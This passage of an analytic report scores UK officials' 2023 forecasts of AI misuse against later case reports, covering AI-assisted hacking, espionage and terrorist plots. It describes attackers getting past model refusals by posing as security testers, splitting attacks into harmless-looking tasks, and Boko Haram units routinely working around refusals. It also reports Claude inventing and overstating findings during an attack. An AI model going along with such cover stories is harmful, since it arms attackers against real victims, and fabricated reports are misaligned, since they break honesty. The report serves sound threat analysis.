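Variability is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that did not, which the forecaster cannot control. To get the other two parts, we group the forecasts by stated probability and see how often the events in each group happened. Discrimination measures how far those frequencies are from the overall frequency, and calibration error measures how far they are from the stated probabilities. In one of Brier's examples, it rained on three of ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, all of it variability (0.3 × 0.7). The real forecaster varied the probability and scored just under 0.10.

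We can't usefully split the score for the 2023 predictions. The eight predictions with official terms would form groups of four, two, one and one, and a frequency based on one event can only be 0% or 100%.

### Four predictions, two possible scores

Suppose predictions 1, 6 and 11 came true: weaker attackers carried out attacks they couldn't have managed before, fraud and similar crimes accelerated, and physical supply chains still hindered sophisticated attacks. Prediction 2 gave full automation of hacking a 30% chance. The table shows the score with and without full automation.

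| Prediction | Stated probability | Squared gap, no full automation | Squared gap, full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weaker attackers | 0.975 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 6. Fraud and other crime | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 11. Supply chains | 0.975 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2. Full automation | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | 0.028 | 0.128 |

The score can more than quadruple depending on whether we count an attack as "fully" automated. People who agree on every fact about the attack could still score the prediction differently, because they disagree about whether it counts if a human approved a few steps. The choice of midpoints matters far less. If full automation did not happen, the score stays between 0.018 and 0.042 whichever values we choose for the four probabilities within their official ranges.

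We could learn little about the officials' judgement from either score. If all four probabilities were exactly right, the expected score would be 0.097, between the two scores. If the predictions were also independent, the officials would get the better score 57% of the time and the worse one 24% of the time.

A run of successes also proves less than it seems to. A badly overconfident forecaster, whose "almost certain" claims come true only 80% of the time, would still get ten in a row right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The list from 2023 has only four such claims, and this forecaster would get all four right 41% of the time. A forecaster whose claims were 97.5% likely to come true would do so 90% of the time. Four out of four would favour the better forecaster by only about two to one, and even that overstates the evidence, because three of the four claims come from the same short document.

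An average score for eight predictions can't show whether the officials of 2023 were well or badly calibrated. In the simulations in Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, even 100 questions often failed to separate two forecasters of different skill. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. The officials weren't competing in a tournament, and a serious mistake can be instructive without any statistics. Intelligence agencies have records long enough to show calibration, and this report covers those records later.

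### Phrases that resist scoring

Vague wording causes trouble even when people are trying to avoid it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. The bet named a maximum price, but near the deadline at the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something, and the matter went to an arbiter. Staff and volunteers at the forecasting website Metaculus check each question before publishing it, but the site still has to annul about 8% of them, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) by Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues. Officials in 2023 were writing to inform ministers and the public, so we should expect their predictions to be harder to score.

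Some phrases fit any outcome, such as "could comprise a large proportion of online content", in prediction 9, and "has the potential to enhance terrorist capabilities", in the passage behind prediction 12. In its 2025 guidance, the government warns analysts against saying that something "might" happen, because this implies a judgement without making clear what it is. Mandel and Barnes could not assign numbers to about 16% of the forecasts they might otherwise have scored, because of words like "could" and "might". To check whether leaving these out had distorted their results, they treated each one as a 50% forecast. That was sensible for their purpose but wouldn't help here, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

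Prediction 7, that risks to political systems would become "as significant as digital risks", makes a comparison without giving a unit. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test, credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock: a clairvoyant who could see the future should be able to say for certain whether the predicted thing happened. Prediction 7 fails this test because officials named no common measure, so even someone who knew about every fake video and every stolen pound could not score it. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrower ones. Here we could ask how many people each kind of harm affected, what it cost, and how often AI played a part. Political risks may well match digital risks on some of these measures but not others, in which case the original comparison has no single answer.

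The deadline "by 2025" in prediction 2 could mean the start or the end of 2025. In the summary of the October report, UK officials gave the same deadline for prediction 15, but in the body they made almost the same prediction for "the next 18 months", to about April 2025. They seem to have treated the two phrases as interchangeable, so spring 2025 may be closest to what they meant. The NCSC also mixed its dates, using "before 2025", "the next eighteen months" and "the next two years" in one short paper.

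How we read "by 2025" could decide whether prediction 2 counts as right. If hackers had first fully automated an attack in the summer of 2025, the prediction would be right under the literal deadline or the April one, but wrong if "by 2025" includes the whole year. The Brier score in the example would be 0.028 or 0.128, depending on the reading. Metaculus avoids this ambiguity by having people write exact deadlines, such as "before January 1, 2040".

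Prediction 4 is a claim about cause, so a proper test needs to compare what happened with what would have happened in the same two years without AI. If attacks rose by 20%, they might have risen by 5% without AI, or by 25%, and no crime statistic can show which.

The NCSC expected AI to make attacks worse by helping attackers sort through stolen data faster and pick out the most valuable files. Investigators can find signs of this in an attacker's chat logs or seized computers. Such evidence can show that AI made a particular attack worse, but not how much AI added to the national total.

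### When the warning changes the outcome

Amodei's written warning about biological weapons applied only if appropriate guardrails were not in place. Suppose that AI systems in July 2026 gave users none of the knowledge they lacked for making such weapons. If developers had added no guardrails, Amodei was wrong. If they had added good ones, his condition was not met and his forecast was never tested. A warning can even prevent the outcome it predicts, when people believe it and take precautions.

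A forecaster can legitimately argue that precautions prevented the predicted danger, but a forecaster who was wrong from the start can make the same argument. To accept it, we need evidence that the precautions were in place and that the danger would have arrived without them. For AI models, unusually, we can often get the second kind of evidence. A company can test its model before adding safeguards, and researchers can remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. If those versions can't supply the knowledge an attacker lacks either, safeguards are not the reason the danger failed to appear. If they can, the forecast about capability was right, and the safeguards may be why no harm followed.

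Crediting the warning itself requires still more evidence, because some precautions, such as Anthropic's own, were in place too early to be a response to Amodei's testimony.

Mandel and Barnes excluded conditional forecasts from their analysis. These made up only 15% of the judgements they collected, so they still had plenty to analyse. Excluding conditional forecasts here would remove the most serious dated warning on the list.

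### Safe predictions and costly mistakes

Safe predictions improve a score even though they take no foresight. If we add prediction 16, the safest on the list, to the four predictions in the example and count it as true, the worse of the two scores falls from 0.128 to 0.103, an improvement of about a fifth. The same report has other safe predictions, including one that developers would almost certainly release larger and better LLMs, and a scorer could make almost any forecaster look good by including enough of them.

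The Brier score depends on how hard the questions are as well as how good the forecaster is. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that it is much easier to get a good score for predicting the weather in Phoenix, where it rarely changes, than in St. Louis, where it often does. Meteorologists can correct for this because they know how often it rains in each city. Nobody had a comparable base rate for AI misuse in 2023, when the technology had been in mass use for less than a year. The best we can do is ask what an informed person would have said at the time, and give little credit for a prediction that nobody would have disputed.

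Tetlock and Mellers also object that the Brier score treats a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad, although the public does not. They write that analysts who were wrong only once "and missed World War III" should not expect acclaim. The objection matters a great deal for security warnings, because exaggerating a small risk of a biological attack may waste some money, while understating it may lead to deaths. An exaggerated probability is still inaccurate, but because the consequences differ, we should record whether a failed prediction was too alarming or too calm.

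### Rules for the verdicts

Whether a prediction was right can depend on how its words are interpreted, so each prediction gets two readings. The strict reading uses the reasonable interpretation that makes the prediction hardest to fulfil, and the lenient reading uses the one that makes it easiest. Together, the two readings give four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The evidence supports the strict reading |
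| Partly borne out | The evidence supports the lenient reading but not the strict one |
| Not borne out | The evidence contradicts even the lenient reading |
| Cannot be settled | The evidence does not decide the lenient reading, or the forecast's condition did not hold |

The strict reading uses an earlier cutoff date than the lenient one for events the forecaster expected, and a later one for events the forecaster thought unlikely. Prediction 1 is that weaker attackers will carry out new kinds of attack, so this must have happened by the end of 2024 on the strict reading, or by the end of 2025 on the lenient one. Prediction 2 is that full automation is unlikely, so the strict reading requires that hackers had not achieved it by the end of 2025, and the lenient reading requires only that they had not achieved it by the end of 2024.

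Even a lenient reading must be one that some evidence could contradict. Otherwise, every prediction that says "could" would count as a partial success. For prediction 12, about assembling knowledge for physical attacks, the lenient reading is that AI could demonstrably do this, and the strict reading is that violent people used it that way. For a causal claim such as prediction 4, the strict reading requires evidence that AI caused the increase. The lenient reading requires only that attacks increased and that attackers demonstrably used AI in them. A comparison with no unit passes the strict test if it holds on every reasonable measure, and the lenient test if it holds on at least one.

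When a forecaster predicted that something would not happen, the lack of known cases supports the prediction only if a case would probably have become known. That is a fair assumption for a large attack that does visible damage, but not for private use of a downloaded model.

A middle verdict is still useful even though we could enter a disputed outcome into the Brier formula as a fraction. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest 0.5 for an event that was as likely as not to have happened. But entering full automation as 0.5 in the worked example improves the score to 0.016, which is better than the officials would get if full automation had clearly not happened, only because their 30% is closer to a half than to zero. Where the two readings differ, it is more honest to calculate the score both ways.

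The verdict covers whether the event happened, not whether the forecaster judged well. Events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, so officials who called full automation unlikely could have been sensible even if hackers achieved it within the forecast period.

Events count by when they happened, even if investigators uncovered them later. Events after the horizon can show how early or late a prediction was, but they don't change the verdict. Forecasters who miss a deadline often reply that the event nearly happened or will happen soon. Tetlock and Mellers accept that these replies may sometimes be right. But without a cut-off, a prediction that something will happen could never fail, and a prediction that it won't would eventually fail if the technology kept improving. So if hackers first fully automated an attack in 2026, prediction 2 would still be borne out, though by a margin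 of months.

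## Case reports of hacking with AI

Most public evidence about hackers' use of AI comes from case reports, in which an AI company or security firm describes misuse that its own staff found. A typical report covers who the attackers probably were, what they asked the model to do, whom they attacked and how the company stopped them. AI companies have a big advantage in studying these cases because they can read the instructions an attacker typed. An investigator examining the victim's systems finds only the break-in and can seldom tell whether a person or a model wrote the code.

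Case reports can show that something happened, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. An AI company's reports leave out hackers who use a rival's model or a downloaded one, as well as those the company fails to catch. The company also chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic warned that the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. People who read only such reports will therefore overestimate how inventive the average hacker is.

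The companies also stand to gain from reporting these cases, because catching spies makes them look vigilant and having a model that can do a hacking team's work makes them look technically impressive. They also have reasons to reassure people. Anthropic stated in the same report that it had found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which may well be true and is also good for sales. Outsiders can't check claims that misuse occurred, or that none was found, without the account records.

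### State hackers try out ChatGPT

OpenAI published its first threat report with its partner Microsoft on 14 February 2024, three weeks after the NCSC's forecast. Microsoft tracks more than 300 hacking groups. Its analysts looked for activity from computers and accounts they already linked to those groups, so they could catch only hackers Microsoft already knew. They passed the details to OpenAI, which closed the accounts.

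Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes five groups caught using a language model, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian military group Forest Blizzard asked about satellites and radar and wanted help with basic scripts. The North Korean group drafted material that was probably meant for phishing attacks on experts who study North Korea. The Iranian group wrote phishing emails, including one that claimed to come from an international development agency, and tried to get code that would help it avoid detection. One Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, mostly used the model as a search engine. When the group asked for help with malicious code, the model refused.

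Microsoft had seen no particularly novel techniques and no significant attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) added that these findings matched the company's earlier tests with outside experts, in which GPT-4 gave hackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond ordinary tools. The record in early 2024 was therefore consistent with the British forecasts, since even professional spies were using AI for reading, writing and simple code, and doing the hacking themselves.

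### One criminal, seventeen victims

Hackers began to delegate more once AI agents worked reasonably well. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. In late 2023 the UK Government wrote in its discussion paper that agents "currently struggle to perform most tasks", because they got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps. By 2025 companies were selling agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that could write and run programs for hours.

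Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described the first big case. A single criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks, and selected which data to take. It then analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes.

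The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He also said one person could now do what might otherwise take a team of sophisticated hackers. The person he described was already sophisticated, so the case is better evidence that AI replaces labour than that it replaces skill.

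Three other cases in the report are more directly about skill. A seller in Britain had offered ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that without Claude he could not have written the encryption or the features that hide the program from security software. North Korean workers who apparently couldn't write basic code or professional English held down remote programming jobs at Western companies to earn money for the regime, which had previously needed years to train people for this work. The third case, by contrast, involved a skilled Chinese group that spent nine months attacking Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases. It used Claude as an adviser and programmer at almost every stage.

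Two months later, OpenAI's staff drew a very different conclusion from their own cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, though these included propagandists and scammers as well as hackers. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that in every case they had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" (quoted in TurnTo23's *Evolution, not revolution*). Both companies may have described their own users correctly, since Anthropic's product was popular with programmers and a hacker who wants an agent to run an attack will choose the best coding agent.

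In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that hackers were using Gemini to work faster but were not yet developing new capabilities. In November it described a newer development, malware that contacts an LLM while running to get commands or new code. Hackers from the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard had used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. About eighteen months earlier, Microsoft had caught the same group asking an LLM for help with basic scripts. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to use Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid detection, but it was experimental, and Google saw no sign that it could break into a victim's system.

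### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The most important case for prediction 2, on full automation, is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group responsible. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

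The operators chose a target and entered it into a system they had built around Claude Code. The system divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless on its own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also pretended to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Claude surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and then stopped for approval. After approval, it tried stolen passwords on internal systems, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value.

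Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The percentage is less exact than it sounds, because Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests and did not define a unit of work. The day after its announcement, the company also corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

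Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported.

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Toby Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) reported complaints that the AI's role was unclear. According to CyberScoop, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of transparency and pointed out that attackers could already do all this with existing tools. Other critics noted that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as suspicious internet addresses, that defenders can search for in their own records. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted one consultant's verdict,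 "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

The complaint about missing evidence is justified, because without technical traces nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the campaign, let alone how much of it Claude had carried out. The complaint that the techniques were old is weaker. Anthropic itself had reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and its claim was about who did the work.

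Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, instead refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. But the method Anthropic described was fairly ordinary. The attackers told Claude they were doing security testing, and much the same story had worked for the extortionist in the August report.

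*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* collects the views of researchers who had found that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human help. This finding is a serious objection to any claim of full autonomy, but it is consistent with a campaign in which people stepped in four to six times and most of the attacks failed.

### Spies, thieves and a hacktivist in 2026

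Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so nearly everything in it happened after the deadlines of the predictions in this section. The report still helps show how early or late the predictions were.

In the main espionage case, Russian-speaking hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. Anthropic considered the evidence consistent with public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian state group. The hackers' AI agents checked whether security products could recognise the group's malware and, if one could, rewrote the malware until it passed. The hackers themselves mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. Microsoft had independently described part of the operation, the theft of data through hotel wifi,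 in July 2026. Its account provides some independent confirmation of the attacks, which was never available for the 2025 campaign, but it doesn't confirm the AI's role in them.

The thieves were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding payment not to leak it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another theft, which lasted about 34 hours, the affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations. In a separate break-in, the criminals went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

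In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, then built a searchable website that exposed people connected with a political movement. Anthropic wrote that AI was turning "low-level" hacktivists into the equivalent of advanced state groups. That may be an exaggeration, but a lone activist breaking into at least 14 targets is roughly what British officials had in mind when they wrote prediction 1.

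### The NCSC's table and 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show which uses are common. The best evidence on that is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), in which Anthropic staff studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques grouped by stage of attack, which produced 13,873 observations. Most of the study year falls within the NCSC's two-year forecast period, which ended in January 2026.

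The comparison is rough because the NCSC forecast uplift, while the study counts what attackers used AI for. Hackers might ask for help constantly and get little out of it. The study also includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Claude Code was misused on 80% of them. A scammer who only wants a well-written email doesn't need a coding agent, so the sample probably contains too much programming and too little phishing. The study doesn't sort the accounts into the NCSC's three types of attacker, so the evidence for giving each type its own column has to come from the cases.

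| Stage of an attack | NCSC's forecast, January 2024 | Evidence to early 2026 | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | moderate for states and organised crime, uplift for novices | agents surveyed several targets at once for a state group and scanned thousands of entry points for a criminal | yes for novices, too low for the other two groups |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | uplift for all, significant for novices | hackers used AI for this from the start, but AI-assisted phishing fell 8.6% between the two halves of the study | right direction, size unclear |
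| Malware and tools that exploit software flaws | realistic possibility for top states, minimal for organised crime, moderate for novices | 560 accounts (67%) developed malware, and a low-skilled seller marketed ransomware | too low for criminals and novices |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | minimal for states and organised crime, none for novices | only 54 accounts (6.5%), but AI did most of this work in the 2025 espionage campaign | right that it would be rare, wrong about how much AI could help |
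| Stealing data | uplift for all | 56% of accounts used AI to collect data from victims' computers, and agents sorted stolen files by value | yes |

The bottom row shows the NCSC's most accurate prediction. In 2025, both the extortionist and the Chinese group used Claude to pick out the most valuable files, as the agency had expected.

The NCSC's least accurate forecast was that AI would give attackers "minimal" help with moving inside networks. This stage accounted for only 0.7% of the study's observations, which seems to fit the forecast, but the few attackers who used AI there were among the most dangerous. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential damage. The 54 accounts that used AI at this stage averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique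 predicted a high score as well. This comparison is partly circular, because an attacker who gets the model to work inside a victim's network will naturally score higher for contribution and damage. The individual cases are stronger evidence. In both the August and the November report, Claude worked inside victims' networks, trying passwords and finding valuable systems. An attacker who can leave that work to an agent and target several victims at once has gained more than minimal help.

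The forecast that AI would give novices no uplift at all was probably wrong too, but the evidence is thinner. The study found more attackers of low and moderate skill using AI during live break-ins in the second half of the study year. It does not report how many of the 54 were novices, and the clearest example, the French-speaking hacktivist, came a few months after the NCSC's deadline.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year it covers to 56% in the second. The paper acknowledges that some of this may be due to better detection, but attackers also shifted toward riskier activities. Use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and to automate data theft by 6.2%, while help with building tools fell by 12%. Attackers'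 skill made little difference to how widely they used AI. The least skilled used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

The NCSC's mistakes seem to stem from its expectation that training data would be the bottleneck. It thought that "to 2025" only attackers with good data, expertise in both AI and hacking, and plenty of money would benefit from sophisticated uses of AI. This makes sense if hackers have to train their own models. Instead, they rented a general-purpose model that someone else had trained at enormous expense, lied to it about their purpose, and connected it to free hacking tools. The NCSC had noted that public models already made home-made ones largely unnecessary for simple operations such as phishing, but it did not expect the same to become true of difficult operations so soon.

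### How AI got better at finding software flaws

In October 2023 the UK Government called experiments in using AI to find software flaws "significantly less mature" than phishing or copied malware. This described the situation at the time, so this report does not assess it as a prediction.

This was still roughly true in early 2025. Hackers and students practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which they exploit deliberately flawed software. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that in less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of one set, meant for high-school students, to solving nearly all of it. On a harder set, the newest model solved about a third within five attempts, up from about 5% a year earlier. But Claude still struggled to find hidden flaws in finished programs without seeing the source code, and it couldn't break into a realistic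 network of about 50 machines by itself.

Six months later, the Chinese group's agents were finding and exploiting weaknesses in organisations' live systems. But most were familiar kinds of weakness, and the agents failed to breach most of their targets.

By 2026, AI could find flaws that nobody had known about. Anthropic described a group of Chinese-speaking hackers in Changsha, at least two of them undergraduates, whose AI agents searched network equipment for flaws around the clock. One of the group's projects found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and another found several in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. The group used models weaker than Anthropic's best. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers. The officials' description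 therefore stayed accurate for about a year and a half, and was badly out of date by the middle of 2026.

### Verdicts on four predictions

| Prediction | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI enables weaker attackers to conduct previously unattainable attacks | by the end of 2024: no good evidence | by the end of 2025: supported | partly borne out |
| 2. AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking | not by the end of 2025: supported | not by the end of 2024: supported | borne out |
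| 3. Criminals are less likely to create novel malware with AI | no newly written, working malware by the end of 2025: contradicted | no malware of a new kind by then: supported | partly borne out |
| 5. More advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | no substantial use in 2024 for advanced malware, finding flaws or moving through networks: supported | no AI-made advanced malware in 2024: supported | borne out |

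Prediction 1 came true late. The hackers that companies caught in 2024 were mostly professionals doing routine work. The British ransomware seller is first known to have been active in January 2025, just after the strict deadline. He is also imperfect evidence, because criminals with no programming skill could already rent ransomware before ChatGPT existed, so his customers gained little new, and Anthropic named no victims. However, he could not have made the ransomware himself before. The North Korean workers are a better example if a fraudulent job counts as an attack, since their work had previously required years of training.

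Flossman's remark about "incremental efficiency gains" is evidence against the prediction even on the lenient reading. But he was speaking about OpenAI's cases, and the prediction requires only that some weaker attackers gained new abilities from any company's model. The officials were right about the direction of change, although "almost certainly" was too confident if their deadline was the start of 2025.

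Whether prediction 3 came true depends on what "novel" means. If it means code that nobody had written before, criminals were producing it by 2025. Besides the ransomware seller, a Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malware that turned up on a public scanning site within two hours, which suggests that someone was already using it. If "novel" means a new kind of malware, criminals had not produced one. The seller's ransomware combined known tricks. Programs that call an LLM while running are arguably a new kind, but state hackers were behind the one Google saw in real attacks, and PROMPTFLUX didn't work well enough to count as a success. Even in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique.

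The lack of known cases in 2024 isn't enough to show that prediction 5 was right, because a state that had trained its own model on stolen malware would have kept it secret. The tests from early 2025 are better evidence. If one of the leading companies could not yet get its newest model to break into a realistic network alone, a spy agency was probably not well ahead of it the year before. The NCSC deserves only modest credit for being right, because its prediction covered a short period. Within a year of the deadline, attackers were doing several of the things it had called unlikely.

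Prediction 2 is the hardest to judge. The argument that AI had fully automated hacking by the end of 2025 rests on the Chinese campaign. Claude did the research, found the weaknesses, wrote the code, used the stolen passwords and sorted the results. Human involvement shrank to a few approvals, some lasting two minutes. Choosing a victim is arguably not part of hacking, and approving a step after reading a summary involves little hacking.

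By March 2025, researchers working with Carnegie Mellon University had tested Claude and other LLMs in the laboratory. Given a special set of software tools and simple instructions, the models could carry out an attack resembling a famous theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. This might seem to refute the prediction, if the prediction was about what AI could do rather than what criminals did with it.

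But the human approvals in the Chinese campaign mattered, because Claude invented results and someone had to check them. Anthropic itself called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and the admission is more credible because the company has an interest in making its model look powerful. People also built the system and made up the cover story, and only a handful of about 30 targets were breached. The laboratory attack copied a known break-in on a simulated network, with tools that experts had designed for the purpose. Neither case is enough to show that AI can "fully automate computer hacking", which is a claim about hacking in general.

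So the prediction held even on the strict reading, which runs to the end of 2025. It would have been much harder to defend with a later deadline, although the NCSC's 2025 update still called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027. In some of the 2026 cases, agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with hardly any supervision. Anthropic still found people choosing the targets, reviewing the results and deciding how to make money from them. But by then people were mostly directing the operation, and they made very few of the decisions a hacker makes.

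## Case reports of terrorists and weapon-makers using AI

A chatbot can do less for a terrorist than for a hacker, because almost all of a hacker's work happens on a computer. Someone planning a bombing also has to get materials, build a working device and take it to the target. In 2023, British officials wrote that AI could help violent people assemble knowledge (prediction 12), but that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly still impede sophisticated attacks (prediction 11).

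### Plots in Europe and North America

In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack, and alleged that the teenager had used AI to plan it. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank, has been collecting such cases. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters had help from a chatbot. It counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. It covers only AI's part in preparing violence, so it leaves out the many extremists who use AI just to make propaganda.

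A list like this includes a plot only if someone discovers it, finds out that the plotter used AI, and makes both facts public. It therefore misses plotters whom nobody caught or whose phones nobody searched. It may also overrepresent careless plotters, since saved chats give the police good evidence.

Broekaert and Webber's *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025) had already reported a marked rise in such cases. According to a summary of their work in *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), plotters used AI to speed up their research, picture how an attack might unfold and get step-by-step guidance. A search engine, a map and a patient accomplice could supply most of that help, so a chatbot may be most useful to the many attackers who have no accomplice. Some of the rise was to be expected, because people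 in general were using chatbots more in 2025.

Some of the attackers carried out their plans. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, in which the man responsible killed himself, and a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, that May. The 16-year-old attacker in Finland used AI to draft his manifesto and to prepare. Outside the two regions, an explosion killed people at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. According to the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, the al-Qaeda-aligned group behind it had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*).

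There is no public evidence in any of these cases that the attacker would have failed without AI. A person doesn't need technical help to stab classmates. The New Delhi group evidently thought it was worth asking a chatbot about bombs, but that doesn't establish whether the answers were useful or whether the group relied on them.

AI-assisted plots also seem to be a minority. Europol's annual terrorism report, *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), counts 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, including failed and foiled ones. The ICCT's eleven plots would equal about a quarter of that number even if they had all taken place in the EU that year, but they come from two continents and 22 months. The comparison is loose, partly because Europol keeps no statistics on violence committed for its own sake, which may best describe the Finnish stabbing. Investigators may also have missed AI use in some of the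 45 attacks.

Cook (2026) reported in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* that those attacks killed six people in all and that none was a major mass-casualty attack. So AI can't have added many terrorism deaths in the EU in 2025.

### What former Boko Haram members said

The best evidence that an organised group has adopted AI comes from a study of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions in north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published the study in July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Until then, most of what researchers knew about jihadists and AI came from online forums and chat groups, where propaganda is easier to see than planning.

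Former members told Juelich that both factions used most of the leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. A former commander recalled first seeing OpenAI's logo at such a workshop, as Chow (2026) reported in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*.

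Both factions then set up specialist units that questioned the models and passed the answers up to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. The units asked for help with faulty weapons, captured military equipment, explosives and tactics, and after an attack they asked what had gone wrong. The models refused some requests, but the trained users got around the refusals often enough to consider them a nuisance. Juelich did not test whether these users could get around the newest safeguards.

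Interviewees credited AI with gains such as more powerful bombs. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men and lost 60 of them, and had learned from AI that "it sometimes makes sense to only send 20". Any competent officer could have given that advice, but it would still be valuable to a group that had no such officer.

This kind of testimony has strengths that other sources lack. An AI company sees the question a user types but not the camp he types it in, and it may not know who he is. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and had built up trust. She spoke to most of her interviewees more than once, and to some many times, which gave her a chance to notice when a story changed. Members of two mutually hostile factions described similar arrangements. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram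 use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

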